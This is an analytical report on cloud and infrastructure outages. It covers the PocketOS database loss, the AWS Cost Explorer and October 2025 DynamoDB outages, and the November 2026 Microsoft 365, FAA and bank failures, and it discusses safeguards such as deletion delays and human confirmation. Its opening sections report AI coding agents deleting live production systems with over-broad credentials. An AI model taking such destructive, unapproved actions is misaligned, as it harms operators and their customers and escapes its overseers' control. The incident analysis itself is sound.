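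Crane wrote that every Railway token was effectively all-powerful. Abdelwahab replied that narrower ones existed, including tokens for a single project or environment, but admitted that Railway had not made the choice obvious. A token restricted to staging would have prevented the loss, but PocketOS wanted its token for managing domains, which may have required access to production. Crane seems to have exaggerated, but he was partly right. The ordinary tokens Abdelwahab describes limit where the holder can act, and none of them would allow changes to domains while forbidding deletion.

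### The missing delay and the misplaced backups

Railway already guarded against accidental deletion by waiting 48 hours to erase the data when a person deleted a volume through its website. Deletion commands sent through the API skipped this delay and needed no confirmation. Abdelwahab explains that customers' automated scripts relied on the API to carry out their commands.

Eleven days earlier, a Railway customer posting as antjanlaban (2026) reported in *Postgress volume lost* that they had used the same API command to remove one of two conflicting volumes and had picked the one containing live data. A Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. The customer wrote "I deleted the wrong one" and did not mention an agent. This incident is the closest test of the "any tool" argument in either case, and it supports the argument well, because the same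 missing safeguard turned a person's mistake into the same kind of loss.

PocketOS's backups did not help at first, because Railway kept them in the same volume as the database. Such backups can help if someone corrupts a table, but deleting the volume deletes them too. The most recent backup that PocketOS could recover by itself was three months old.

The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived at rental offices to collect cars, and the offices had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Firms that had joined recently were missing from the restored database, but the payment system continued to bill them.

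Railway also kept separate off-site disaster backups, which it used to recover the data, but too late for that Saturday's rentals. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible. Crane announced the recovery on 27 April, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reported that the restoration was apparently complete.

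### Who could have prevented the losses most cheaply

One company held nearly all the roles in the Cost Explorer case, while the PocketOS case involved several.

| Role | Cost Explorer | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| Agent supplier | Amazon | Anysphere (the tool) and Anthropic (the model) |
| Provider | Amazon | Railway (hosting) and PocketOS (rental software) |
| Operator | Amazon | PocketOS |
| Customer | Users of Cost Explorer in one region | Car-rental firms |

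Amazon could have prevented the 13-hour Cost Explorer outage by requiring the second approval that its engineers normally needed. That approval would have taken a colleague a few minutes.

Railway was probably in the best position to prevent the PocketOS deletion. It had already built the 48-hour delay and knew that the API skipped it, and one change would protect every customer. PocketOS could also have kept the token out of the agent's reach and stored a recent backup with another company, both at little expense. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* reported that Crane faced criticism. But he says he didn't know what the token could do, and it is harder to guard against a danger nobody has pointed out. Anysphere could have made Cursor stop for approval before any command that deletes data, although Cursor would have had to recognise such commands across thousands of services.

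The rental firms could not have prevented the deletion, because they neither chose the agent nor held the token. Probably few of them had heard of Railway. This makes the case a small example of systemic failure. A daily printout of bookings would have been a cheap fallback that let them hand over most of the cars on Saturday.

### Why both failures stayed small

Cost Explorer reports on spending, and customers can usually wait a day to see a bill. Amazon says that computing, storage and databases kept working, and that the fault affected only one of its 39 regions. The similar accident in 2012 did more harm, mostly because the deletion hit load balancers, which customers' services needed constantly. It took Netflix offline on Christmas Eve.

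At PocketOS, the token gave access to everything in the company's Railway account but not to other customers' accounts, which kept the damage from reaching those customers. It did not protect the rental firms, because PocketOS kept their records in the database that the agent deleted. An agent with an equally powerful credential inside Railway itself might have reached many customers' databases, though neither report suggests that such an agent exists.

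### The safeguards added afterwards

After the Cost Explorer outage, AWS introduced staff training and began requiring a second engineer to approve access to live systems. This should catch some excess permissions, but the second engineer doesn't approve each action. If an engineer gets access to fix a fault and their agent has the same permissions, the agent might still delete the system.

AWS had relied on a safeguard similar to peer review before. In 2012 it said that requiring approval for each access would have prevented the load-balancer deletion, and that it normally blocked access to production data. The permanent access in 2012 and the broad role in 2025 were both configuration errors that left gaps in existing protections. Peer review could fail in the same way unless AWS regularly checks for roles that bypass it.

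A Railway employee confirmed in sungkhum's forum thread, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, that the company had extended the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API. Railway also delayed the deletion of backups and promised to make each token's scope clearer. The delay works without detecting whether an agent sent the command, so it would also have helped the customer who deleted the wrong volume by hand. An application would still stop working when its volume disappeared, but its owner could restore the data quickly. The delay would probably not help if an agent emptied the database and left the volume in place, as in the rebuilt Replit incident.

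Crane had asked for a confirmation step that an agent could not complete by itself. Abdelwahab's post does not announce such a step for the API. Wang and colleagues found that none of the five models caused harm when a user had to confirm the action. This supports Crane's proposal, although a tired engineer may confirm without reading.

They also tested a warning, shown after each tool output, that named the hazard and its consequence. It reduced the rate of harm for all five models, and the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell to 2%. With a note of the same length that didn't mention the hazard, the rate stayed between 83% and 98%. Those figures are far above the overall rates, so this test presumably used incidents that agents repeated especially often. Writing a warning that names the hazard requires knowing about it in advance. Railway did know about the hazard in its own system, because its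 documentation stated that the command would permanently delete the volume and all its data, but Crane says the agent never read the documentation.

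## How AWS's own automation disabled a region in October 2025

The agents in the Cost Explorer and PocketOS cases each reportedly deleted a live system, but the damage stayed small. On 20 October 2025, an ordinary program at AWS deleted one outdated file of instructions, which left a single address record empty. Banks, shops and government departments on three continents lost services, and AWS took more than 14 hours to restore normal operation in its Northern Virginia region, a group of data centres known as us-east-1.

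AWS's official account, *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)*, attributes the outage to a hidden software defect. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?* raised two questions the summary left open, which were why one program had fallen so far behind another and why a clean-up had deleted addresses still in use. Craig Howard, an AWS engineer, answered both in a December 2025 talk. Kazuya published a machine-made transcript of it in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. Neither the summary nor the talk lists an AI agent as a cause.

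Times below are in UTC. Britain was one hour ahead and Virginia four hours behind.

### The planner and the three enactors

The failure began in DynamoDB, a database that AWS rents to customers and also uses to run many of its own services. Requests reach its servers through hundreds of load balancers in each region. To connect, a program looks up DynamoDB's web address in DNS and gets the numerical address of one load balancer. AWS often has to change these DNS records, for example to add capacity or steer traffic away from faulty equipment, so it automated the updates.

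A program called the DNS Planner monitors the load balancers and regularly writes a new plan, a text file that lists which ones to use and how much traffic each should receive. A second program, the DNS Enactor, applies the plan by changing the records in Route 53, Amazon's DNS service. Three copies of the Enactor run in separate groups of data centres, so that work can continue if one group fails. The copies do not communicate with each other, but a lock allows only one at a time to change a given address. If the lock is taken, a copy waits and tries again.

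Before starting on a plan, each copy checked that the plan was newer than the last one applied, but it did not check again as it worked through the list of addresses. This was normally harmless, because a copy finished quickly and the next update would correct the addresses if a slightly older plan had overwritten a newer one.

### How the record became empty

A race condition is a fault in which the result depends on the order in which independent programs act. In this case, one Enactor failed to get the lock several times in a row, which Howard called very unusual, and it waited longer after each failure. Howard made up the plan numbers in the table for illustration.

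| Step | What happened | Plan in use at DynamoDB's main address |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enactor A checked that plan 110 was new and began applying it | An earlier plan |
| 2 | A waited repeatedly for the lock while the Planner wrote many newer plans | Newer plans |
| 3 | Enactor B applied plan 145 to every address and started a clean-up of very old plans | 145 |
| 4 | A finally got the lock and applied plan 110, relying on its outdated check | 110 |
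| 5 | B's clean-up deleted plan 110 because it was so old | None |

The Enactors were constantly installing new plans, which might have ended the outage quickly, but every later update failed until engineers intervened. Each update also saved a pointer to the plan it was replacing, so that engineers could return to it quickly. The code could not handle an update when the active plan was missing, because there was nothing to point to. The pointer and the new plan had to change together or not at all, so the new plan could not be installed either.

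Surfing Complexity's *AWS re:Invent talk on their Oct 25 incident* (2025) lists five mechanisms that together caused the failure: the multiple Enactors, the lock, the clean-up, the all-or-nothing update and the rollback pointer. AWS had added each one to make the system easier to manage or more reliable. After the outage, its engineers built a mathematical model of the system and found that later software changes had introduced the race condition, so even a perfect review of the original design would have missed it.

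### From one database to the rest of the region

New connections to DynamoDB began failing at 06:48, and the failure spread to AWS services that depended on it. Some customers could not sign in to the web console where they manage their servers, and none could open a support case. The support site had switched to another region as designed. AWS had also prepared for a failure of the service that supplies account details, but after the switch that service returned invalid responses instead, which led the site to lock out legitimate users.

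The outage also affected other regions. For about an hour and a half, customers worldwide could not use one login method for Redshift, Amazon's database for analysing data, because a defect made Redshift rely on a service in Northern Virginia. Customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use those copies, although updates to and from Virginia lagged.

Rented servers that were already running kept working, but customers could not start new ones. A program that manages AWS's physical machines holds a temporary lease on each machine. It must renew the lease every few minutes, which requires DynamoDB. As leases expired, the machines became unavailable for new servers.

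Engineers identified the DNS fault at 07:38 and restored the records at 09:25. Most customers could reach DynamoDB again by 09:40, after their systems had discarded stored DNS responses that contained no address.

### Why recovery took twelve more hours

When DynamoDB returned, the lease program tried to renew leases across the whole region. There were so many leases that attempts timed out before finishing, and each failure added work to the queue. The program soon stopped making progress. This resembles the self-sustaining overload that no agent fully diagnosed in the SREGym tests.

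AWS had no established procedure for this situation. Its engineers tried several remedies, then at 11:14 began limiting incoming work and restarting some of the machines that ran the lease program. This cleared the queues, and by 12:28 every lease was back in place.

Servers could now start, but many had no working network connection because the program that sends network settings to new servers had hours of delayed updates to process. The delays in sending these settings lasted until 17:36.

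AWS's automated health checks also gave wrong results. Its Network Load Balancer service regularly tests the machines that handle traffic and removes any that fail. The service was bringing new servers into use before their network settings had arrived, so some tests failed even though the equipment was healthy. The results alternated between pass and fail, so the service repeatedly removed machines and put them back. This extra work slowed the checking system, and the slow checks triggered automatic failover away from whole groups of data centres. Connections failed for customers whose remaining machines could not carry the load.

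AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 13:52. At 16:36 engineers turned off the automatic failover, which brought the healthy machines back and ended the connection errors. They turned it back on at 21:09.

Other automation caused similar problems. After health checks failed, it shut down servers behind Lambda, which runs customers' code on demand, while replacements were still hard to start. Redshift's automation tried to replace machines whose credentials had expired, and the affected databases became unusable while they waited for new machines. AWS restored the last databases at 11:05 on 21 October, more than 28 hours after the outage began.

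Recovery also took somewhat longer because engineers had limited requests for new servers to protect the recovering systems. They removed those limits gradually between 18:23 and 20:50, since lifting them all at once could have caused another overload.

### Effects on businesses and public services

The fault began before 3 a.m. in Virginia, which was just before the working day in Britain. Customers of Lloyds, Halifax and Bank of Scotland had trouble with online banking, and Retail Banker International's *AWS outage industry reaction* reports that the outage affected customers of the Australian bank ANZ on and off for much of the day. MPA's *Lloyds, Halifax, HMRC all hit by massive Amazon problem* also lists National Rail and a London Stock Exchange Group data feed among the services affected.

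A minister's written answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Amazon Web Services* (2025), confirmed that the outage affected the Home Office, the tax authority HMRC, the driver-licensing agency DVLA and the welfare department DWP. From about 9:30 a.m., people who tried to log in to file a tax return got an error message, according to Scott's *What does the AWS outage mean for Making Tax Digital?* (2025). A Treasury minister later said that most of HMRC's core systems would keep running in an internet outage, according to Parallel Parliament's *Revenue and Customs* (2025). Even if they did, that would be little help to taxpayers who couldn't log in.

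In the House of Lords the next day, Viscount Stansgate asked whether the affected public bodies had known they depended on a site on the American east coast. The minister, Lord Leong, replied that most knew about AWS's large market share (Parallel Parliament, 2025). That did not answer the question, because a department can know it uses AWS without knowing which region its services depend on.

Parametrix's *AWS us-east-1 Outage* (2025) lists disruption in the United States at the payment service Venmo, the share-trading app Robinhood, the ride-hailing firm Lyft, Zoom and McDonald's, among others. About 30% of the more than 7,000 online service providers that Parametrix monitors had some disruption. In the later phase, firms with a morning peak suffered most because they could not add servers as demand rose. Firms that already had enough servers running had less trouble once DynamoDB recovered.

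The outage-tracking site Downdetector received over 11 million reports from users of more than 2,500 companies, according to Salina Post (2025). These reports show how widely people noticed the outage, but a failed game and a failed bank payment count equally in the total.

Parametrix estimates that US companies lost $500 million to $650 million. It says the estimate draws on its monitoring and data from 3,000 past outages, but does not explain how it converted hours of disruption into dollars. Parametrix sells outage insurance, so it benefits if people think the losses were large. The estimate excludes companies outside the United States, and the British government said nine days after the outage that it did not yet know the cost.

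CyberCube (2025), which models risk for insurers, estimated insured losses at $38 million to $581 million and expected them to fall towards the lower end. It also calculated that the outage had probably affected nearly 70,000 organisations, based on a model of which cloud services organisations depend on rather than a count of reported failures. The two loss estimates are compatible, because many businesses had no suitable insurance or had policies that cover only longer outages.

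### What AWS changed

AWS first switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide, finishing at 12:38 on the day of the outage. It could do this safely because the existing records kept working without them. It then announced a change for each of the main faults.

| Fault | Change |
|---|---|
| An old plan replaced a newer one | Fix the race and add protections against applying incorrect plans |
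| Health checks removed working capacity | Limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove when failed checks trigger failover |
| The lease program became overloaded | Test its recovery process at large scale |
| Network settings arrived late | Limit incoming work according to the length of the queue |

Engineers had fixed the race condition and validated the fix by 22 October, and the repaired automation was running in every region by 28 October, according to Kazuya's transcript. Howard's talk covered only DynamoDB, so it does not confirm that AWS completed the other three changes.

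The limit on removing capacity is the change most relevant to operations agents. Suppose a service has 100 servers and needs 70 to carry its traffic. If faulty checks remove 40, the remaining 60 are overloaded. A limit of 10 removals would leave 90 in service and give engineers time to investigate. But if those 40 servers really had failed, the limit would keep 30 of them in service, where they would receive a third of the traffic.

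Such a limit, built into the infrastructure, could restrain an engineer, a faulty health check and an AI agent equally well. In 2017 an engineer mistyped a command and removed more servers than intended in the same region, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)*.

AWS is also dividing DynamoDB into cells, separate copies that each serve some of the customers and act as bulkheads. Parts of DynamoDB already had cells in October 2025, but DNS management did not, which is why one bad record could affect the whole region. Each cell is now due to get its own DNS management system. Howard said this requires customers to update the software they use to connect, so the work will take time.

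Another option is to make routine changes more slowly. Most new plans added capacity or shifted traffic, which was rarely urgent. Howard said the race would not have appeared if the Planner had produced fewer plans. AWS could send these changes through a slow process and keep a fast one for emergencies. But engineers would rarely use the fast process, so they might not discover that it was broken until they needed it.

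### What an AI agent might have changed

Constellation Research's *AWS delivers outage post mortem* asks what will happen when AI agents make this kind of problem worse. The outage is only indirect evidence about AI agents, because the only AI tool AWS described using was Amazon Q, an assistant that helped engineers analyse the failure afterwards.

An agent could probably have helped with the first diagnosis, because it can read all the alarms and logs at once. The team responsible received hundreds of alarms and took 15 minutes to find the one that pointed to the cause. Tired engineers also struggled to tell apart the plans' long, random identifiers. An instant diagnosis would have brought the repair forward by at most 50 minutes in an outage that lasted over 14 hours. But leases were expiring throughout those first hours, so an earlier repair would have left fewer to renew and might have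 prevented the later overload.

Amazon Q's performance suggests some caution about letting agents make repairs. When engineers gave it the logs, it picked out a failure at 06:49:33, more than half a minute after the record became empty. Howard said that it had found an effect rather than the cause. This still showed the engineers which part of the logs to read. During the outage, however, an agent with permission to act might have tried to repair the effect, for example by restarting the Enactors. That would probably have achieved nothing, because the missing plan would have blocked them again.

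The agent would also have had to keep working during the outage. Many of the engineers' repair tools relied on the Enactor, the component that had broken. An agent that stored its records in DynamoDB, or signed in through a service that did, could have failed too.

An agent could also have repeated the delayed Enactor's mistake, because a system's state may change between when the agent reads it and when it makes a repair. Agents in the SREGym tests typically needed several minutes for a repair, and waiting for human approval would add to that. The safest remedy is for the infrastructure to check the state again at the moment of the change. AWS's lock already did this in part, because an update succeeded only if the Enactor still held the lock. Also checking the plan's age at that moment would probably have stopped the old plan, though AWS would have needed an exception for engineers who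 deliberately return to an earlier one.

The health checks would have been harder for an agent to handle. An agent that trusted them might have replaced working servers, adding requests to a system that already had trouble starting new ones. A better agent might have noticed that the failures followed the delays in network settings, and proposed turning off automatic failover well before engineers did so at 16:36. But if the servers really had been broken, turning it off would have sent customers' traffic to them. Requiring an engineer's approval for that step would be reasonable, since a few minutes' delay is small compared with the nearly three hours the engineers took.

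## The outages of November 2026: Microsoft 365, US air traffic and the banks

AWS's automation mainly disabled one region in October 2025. Thirteen months later, a failure at Microsoft began in North America and spread around the world. From 16:20 UTC on 12 November 2026 to 16:10 the next day, most users of Exchange Online, the email service behind Outlook, could not reach their mailboxes. On 13 November, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted departures across the country. Several banks, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA) had outages in the following days.

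Many people suspected that AI had caused these failures. There is almost no evidence of this for Microsoft or the FAA. There is some evidence that AI played a part at the banks and the NSA, but it concerns hurried repairs to flaws that AI had found, rather than an agent breaking something.

### A July fix and a shared gateway

Email programs connect to Exchange Online through gateway servers. According to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), released on 20 November, a hidden Windows defect made these servers stop responding under heavy load. The defect affected only the configuration that Exchange Online used, so ordinary Windows computers were not at risk.

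Microsoft had introduced the defect itself, in a fix for the gateways. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) quotes Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive vice-president, as saying that Microsoft rolled the fix out worldwide over several weeks from July and that it then ran for more than three months without trouble. A gradual rollout normally lets engineers catch a bad change while it affects few customers, but the conditions that exposed this defect did not arise until November.

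The defect caused lock contention, which occurs when many tasks queue for the same shared resource, as iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage* explains. The problem was worse on newer servers. A server with more processor cores can run more tasks at once, so more of them compete for the lock. Microsoft had mostly tested the fix on weaker machines with fewer cores, which is usually a cautious choice because software that runs well on a weak machine should also run well on a strong one.

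The load on the gateways began to grow 15 hours before the outage. At 01:07 UTC on 12 November, a routing fault in the US East region caused timeouts in Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage*. In response, automation moved Teams traffic to a gateway that Exchange Online also used. Nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was offline at the time, and then North American traffic reached its daily peak. Microsoft says the gateways could have handled all of this if not for the defect.

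A rough calculation shows why the combination was dangerous. Only the 14% of servers offline is Microsoft's figure, and the others are illustrative. Suppose 100 servers normally share the load, and Teams adds 20%. With 14 servers offline, the other 86 each carry about 40% more than usual, which healthy servers might be able to handle. But if the defect freezes ten of them, the remaining 76 each carry about 58% more than usual, which makes the next server more likely to freeze.

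### How failover spread the failure

Lamanna described the Teams failover as a normal part of operations, and for 15 hours it caused no visible harm. Once the gateway servers began to freeze, Microsoft's traffic management started a different failover, moving users from the frozen servers to working ones, which then froze under the extra load. IBTimes UK reports that when North America ran out of capacity, the system sent the region's traffic elsewhere in the world.

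The outage was both a common-cause failure and a cascade. The July fix had put the same weakness into gateway servers around the world, and redirected traffic triggered it in one server after another. Spare capacity in other regions offered less protection than it seemed to, because the servers there could fail in the same way.

Microsoft had divided the gateway into regions and thousands of capacity units, and these partitions should have contained the damage. Lamanna said that they did not, "due to a separate issue" that he did not explain, according to iTnews. It is therefore impossible to tell from his summary whether the design was wrong or a sound design had a bug.

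Even a bulkhead without bugs can conflict with failover between regions, because if traffic may cross a partition in an emergency, an overload can cross too. If Microsoft had kept North American traffic in North America, users there would still have lost their email, but users in Europe and Asia might have kept theirs. The drawback is that in smaller failures, traffic could not move to a neighbouring region that could have handled it safely.

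Teams, SharePoint and OneDrive recovered earlier than email because they could switch to Microsoft's other gateway system and Exchange Online could not. Lamanna called the two systems "independent and heterogeneous", which means that Microsoft built them differently and one defect is unlikely to disable both. The difference in recovery is fairly good evidence that a differently built alternative protects better than more copies of the same system. But the arrangement also hurt Exchange Online, because the ability to switch gateways let Teams add to Exchange Online's load.

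### Why recovery took nearly a day

At first the failure looked like a surge in traffic. By 19:20 UTC, three hours after the outage began, Microsoft had established that the problem was the number of servers out of service, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026). Twelve hours later, engineers reversed the faulty change on part of the capacity.

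Microsoft's usual tools for undoing a change were little help because the change was months old. Engineers had to build a new update that restored the earlier code. They then had to take each frozen server out of service, restart it, apply the update, restart it again and return it to service.

As soon as servers returned to service, they received a backlog of waiting traffic and froze again. AWS's lease program had a similar problem in 2025, when too much waiting work stopped it from making progress. Microsoft's automated recovery was not built for such a broad failure, so engineers worked on large blocks of servers, in some cases more than half a region at once, presumably so that enough servers would return together to share the backlog.

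Microsoft extended the time Exchange Online keeps trying to deliver a message from 24 hours to 48, El Cronista reports. This protected delayed email, and all queued business messages eventually arrived. Some messages to consumer mailboxes inactive for more than 30 days expired, according to IBTimes UK, so the claim in Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) that no email was lost is slightly too strong.

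The engineers also had trouble sharing what they knew. They exchanged more than 11,000 messages across 11 Teams chats while trying to keep track of theories and decisions, according to Reuters' *Microsoft declares 'Code Red' after historic outage, internal memos show* (2026). Amanda Silver, a Microsoft vice-president, called this a "fog of war" in an internal memo and said the diagnostic data was scattered across separate tracking systems, according to Mint's *What is 'Code Red' declared by Microsoft after historic Outlook, Teams outage*.

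Microsoft now plans to use AI agents to help engineers analyse such data. Letting an agent make the repair would be riskier. An agent that had learned from ordinary incidents might have tried all the usual remedies for an overloaded service, none of which would have fixed this outage. Restarted servers froze again, redirecting traffic spread the failure, and undoing the latest change would not have helped because a different change was at fault.

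### Where Microsoft's accounts differ

Microsoft's explanation changed several times. The company first blamed an earlier network capacity upgrade that caused trouble after a recent network change, according to IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026). Lamanna's summary of 16 November was the first to mention the July defect, and the final report four days later changed some of the details.

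| Question | Lamanna's summary, 16 November | Final report, 20 November |
|---|---|---|
| Why was about 14% of capacity offline? | An unrelated issue the day before | Planned maintenance, during the rollout of a new version |
| Which servers does "more than 80% unresponsive" describe? | The gateway's servers | The gateway's servers in North America |
| Why did Teams traffic move? | A routine failover | A failover after a routing fault in US East |

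The reason for the missing capacity matters mainly for judging Microsoft's responsibility. An unexpected fault the day before would be partly bad luck, but Microsoft controls the timing of its own maintenance. If maintenance was the cause, Microsoft could have paused the rollout when Teams traffic arrived, or brought the servers back before the American peak. But by its account the gateways still had enough capacity, so engineers had no obvious reason to do either. Lamanna said the servers were due to return through "routine maintenance and health processes", so it is also possible that a fault interrupted planned work.

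The change to the 80% figure makes the collapse look somewhat smaller. The outage still reached other regions, but the figure doesn't measure how much of the world's gateway capacity failed. Several news articles repeated the broader version before the final report came out.

Lamanna said Teams moved to the primary gateway, but according to press accounts of the final report, it moved to a redundant one. Both could be right if the same gateway was the main one for Exchange Online and a spare for Teams.

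### Effects on courts, police and businesses

The outage began at 11:20 a.m. on the US east coast and 4:20 p.m. in Britain. It continued through nearly all of Friday's working day in Britain and all of it in Japan. Not everyone lost service for the full period. Severity varied by region, time and connection method, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026).

Deutscher (2026), in *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues*, reports that 450 million users lost access to their inboxes. IBTimes Australia reports that Microsoft 365 has 430 million users in total, so Deutscher's figure is probably the size of the service rather than the number of people who lost access.

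IBTimes Australia lists problems at the Philippine Supreme Court, in Singapore's court systems and in the service that Japanese government employees use for daily work. Staff at the US House of Representatives said legislative work stopped for the day. Some law enforcement agencies struggled to process bail payments, and a delay could keep someone in jail who had arranged to pay.

In Britain, some police forces had trouble with email and online crime reporting. The National Police Chiefs' Council told people with urgent concerns to telephone instead, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*. The telephone was a good fallback because it did not depend on Exchange Online. A council that used Exchange Online would probably have lost email contact with residents, but its staff could still have talked to one another on Teams, which worked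 for most of the outage. The outage also affected hospitals.

The reported effects on businesses were mostly delays. The luxury-goods company Richemont postponed its quarterly results, and the vehicle maker Workhorse moved its results call from 12 to 16 November. The Indian airlines IndiGo, Air India and Akasa Air had trouble answering passengers by email, according to Rediff's *Why Microsoft took so long to recover from massive outage*.

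OpenAI and Anthropic also reported errors in the connectors that let their products read a customer's Microsoft 365 data. An operations agent could have a similar dependency. If it has to get approval by email before making a repair, an email outage could delay the repair.

Customers could have done little to prevent this. A firm that rents cloud servers can pay for copies in a second region, but a firm that buys a ready-made email service has little control over how the provider arranges failover. Such a firm can still keep a second way to communicate, as the police did.

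### Microsoft's planned repairs

After the outage, Microsoft declared a "Code Red", its term for its most urgent internal work. It plans to shrink failure zones, partition the gateway's capacity and change how Teams traffic responds to a failure, Windows Central reports. Some of the work will continue into 2027, and some has no date yet, according to 365Fanatic.

The Code Red also covers load shedding, which means refusing some requests so that others succeed. Suppose a server can answer 100 requests a second and 130 arrive. If it refuses 30, most users still get their email, but if it accepts them all, the queue grows until nobody does. The limit on accepted requests has to be below the load at which servers freeze, and before November Microsoft did not know that the July fix had lowered that load.

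Microsoft has set a target of resolving future incidents worldwide within an hour. In November its engineers needed three hours just to rule out a traffic surge. An hour leaves little time for people to diagnose a fault and approve each step, so Microsoft may automate more of its response to meet the target, using scripts or agents. This is an inference, since the plans in the memos are for agents to help engineers diagnose faults.

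A second one-hour target concerns security fixes. Jason Henderson, who runs the core Microsoft 365 services, wrote in a separate memo that one urgent fix had taken five to six days to reach all systems, according to Mint. He wants the most urgent fixes to go from detection to safe worldwide deployment in an hour. This would give attackers less time to exploit a known flaw, but it would also leave almost no time to notice a bad fix in one region before it reached the others. Slower rollouts can miss defects too, as the July defect went unnoticed through a rollout lasting weeks. Many bad fixes cause trouble much sooner, though, and an hour could be too short to catch them.

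### The US ground stop

The FAA's outage began with its communications network. Controllers were receiving unreliable information, so on Friday 13 November the agency ordered a nationwide ground stop, which keeps aircraft from taking off. It lifted the order at about 8:15 p.m. Eastern time. Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, describes the ground stop as the longest nationwide one since the attacks of 11 September 2001.

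According to the FAA's early findings, its old telecommunications equipment became unstable after receiving about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds (IBTimes UK, *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?*, 2026). Modern equipment would probably handle that rate, 200 to 250 attempts a second, easily.

Investigators identified two sites that might have been involved: a radar facility in Amarillo, Texas, and a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, where the contractor L3Harris had installed a new router. The FAA blocked both sites, which helped stabilise the network, and disabled a broadcasting function on the new routers as a precaution.

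Blocking the sites worked like a bulkhead added by hand, a barrier that stops a failure from spreading. The ground stop was similar to load shedding, because the agency gave up most of its normal service so that controllers had fewer aircraft to handle with poor information and could keep those already in the air safe. Some radar feeds and radio frequencies kept working throughout, and controllers used them to land those aircraft.

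Deutscher may well be right that the router at El Dorado caused the outage, but FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford said on 14 November that investigators were still trying to identify the defective equipment and the root cause. He also said there was "zero evidence of anything AI-related", though he was speaking one day after the failure, so his statement can't rule out much. Still, the early findings point to a familiar kind of fault, in which new equipment overloads old equipment, and AI isn't needed to explain them.

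The FAA counted about 12,462 cancelled flights on 13 November, including 9,082 at major airlines. A figure of more than 18,000 has also circulated. It most likely includes later days, when airlines were still trying to restore their schedules. The FAA's count is better for the day itself, but it overstates the effect of the ground stop, because the FAA warned that some of those flights were cancelled for other reasons.

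### Did AI cause the wider wave?

More outages followed early the next week. On Monday 16 November, JPMorgan Chase had transaction delays, and several applications that United Airlines pilots use went down for 30 minutes. On Tuesday an internal update at Apple disrupted the App Store and iCloud sign-ins, according to IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft 365 Down Again?*. The NSA's internal network for classified information failed the same day. Bank of America and Wells Fargo also had outages that week.

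Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin suggested on Monday that AI systems that can write and change code could be contributing to the outages. Microsoft had already denied that its outage was linked to cyberattacks or AI agents. It has a commercial reason to deny a link to AI agents because it sells them, but the July defect and the overload explain the outage well without them. El Cronista reports that Microsoft's final report also ruled out AI tools. This could mean only that no AI tool acted on the day of the outage, or also that none helped write the July fix.

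A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked the outages at the banks and the NSA to badly installed patches, which are software updates that repair security flaws, according to Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*. On this account, companies were rushing to install so many patches because new AI models had become very good at finding flaws, and attackers could use similar models to find the same ones.

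Forlini also cites a Washington Sun report that bank chief executives and the NSA had told Congress the same thing. Warner is vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, so his office may have learned it from those conversations, in which case the two reports would not be independent evidence. JPMorgan Chase publicly blamed an internal software bug. This is compatible with Warner's account, because a patch can contain a bug, but does not confirm it. A bank might also prefer to blame urgent security work because it sounds more responsible than carelessness.

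Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, made a broader claim. According to Deutscher, he said the authorities believed that the recent disruptions occurred because companies were patching "on much larger scale". That explanation does not fit the two largest cases well. The FAA's problems followed an equipment installation. Microsoft's defect came from a fix, but the fix had been in place for months, and the company denies that AI was involved.

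Some experts doubt that the outages had a shared cause. Liz Fong-Jones of Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, told Walker that the incidents had very little in common and that cascading failures have been happening for decades. The security technologist Bruce Schneier said that people tend to see patterns in coincidences.

Downdetector's figures give the sceptics some support. It received nearly 6 million problem reports from the United States in the seven days to 16 November, the highest weekly total for a year. Yet it counted only three major outages in the previous 30 days, compared with a typical five. Reports can be high when major outages are few, because one failure at a service as large as Outlook produces a great many reports. But the figures stop before the failures at Apple and the NSA, and they don't show what caused any outage.

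### How much patching, and whether better methods would help

The most concrete evidence of patch volume comes from Bank of America, which hired 1,000 contractors to help 3,000 of its own employees patch flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed, according to Forlini, who cites CNBC. Deutscher writes that AI models found thousands of vulnerabilities within a few months. Nikesh Arora, who runs the security company Palo Alto Networks, blamed some of the outages on a "deluge of patches", although his company benefits when customers worry about security.

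This evidence makes it likely that patching has risen sharply, but the share of patches that cause outages can't be calculated from it. Companies would need to publish how many patches they installed, and how many caused an outage, before and after the new models arrived.

More patches would cause more outages even if engineers were as careful as before. Suppose one patch in 1,000 causes an outage. A bank that installs 200 a month would have an outage about every five months, and one that installs 2,000 would have about two a month. Hurried testing would cause even more outages. David Woods, an emeritus professor of systems engineering at Ohio State University, told Walker that organisations were cutting out cross-checks, stress tests and other safeguards to work faster and more cheaply.

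Amit Shah, who runs InstaLILY AI, calls the outages "a failure of implementation". He argues that an AI tool can find a flaw in seconds without identifying what else the fix will break, and that the person who approves the patch sees only the recommendation. If he is right, better information about which systems depend on the faulty one would prevent many outages. Someone who approves an operations agent's repair plan has the same problem.

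Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance disagrees that this is a failure of implementation. He told Forlini that staff don't always have time to test updates fully, because attackers can exploit known flaws in the meantime. He expects the number of patches to peak and then fall as companies fix the underlying flaws. He compares the work to closing a bridge to repair a crack, which is disruptive but better than letting it collapse.

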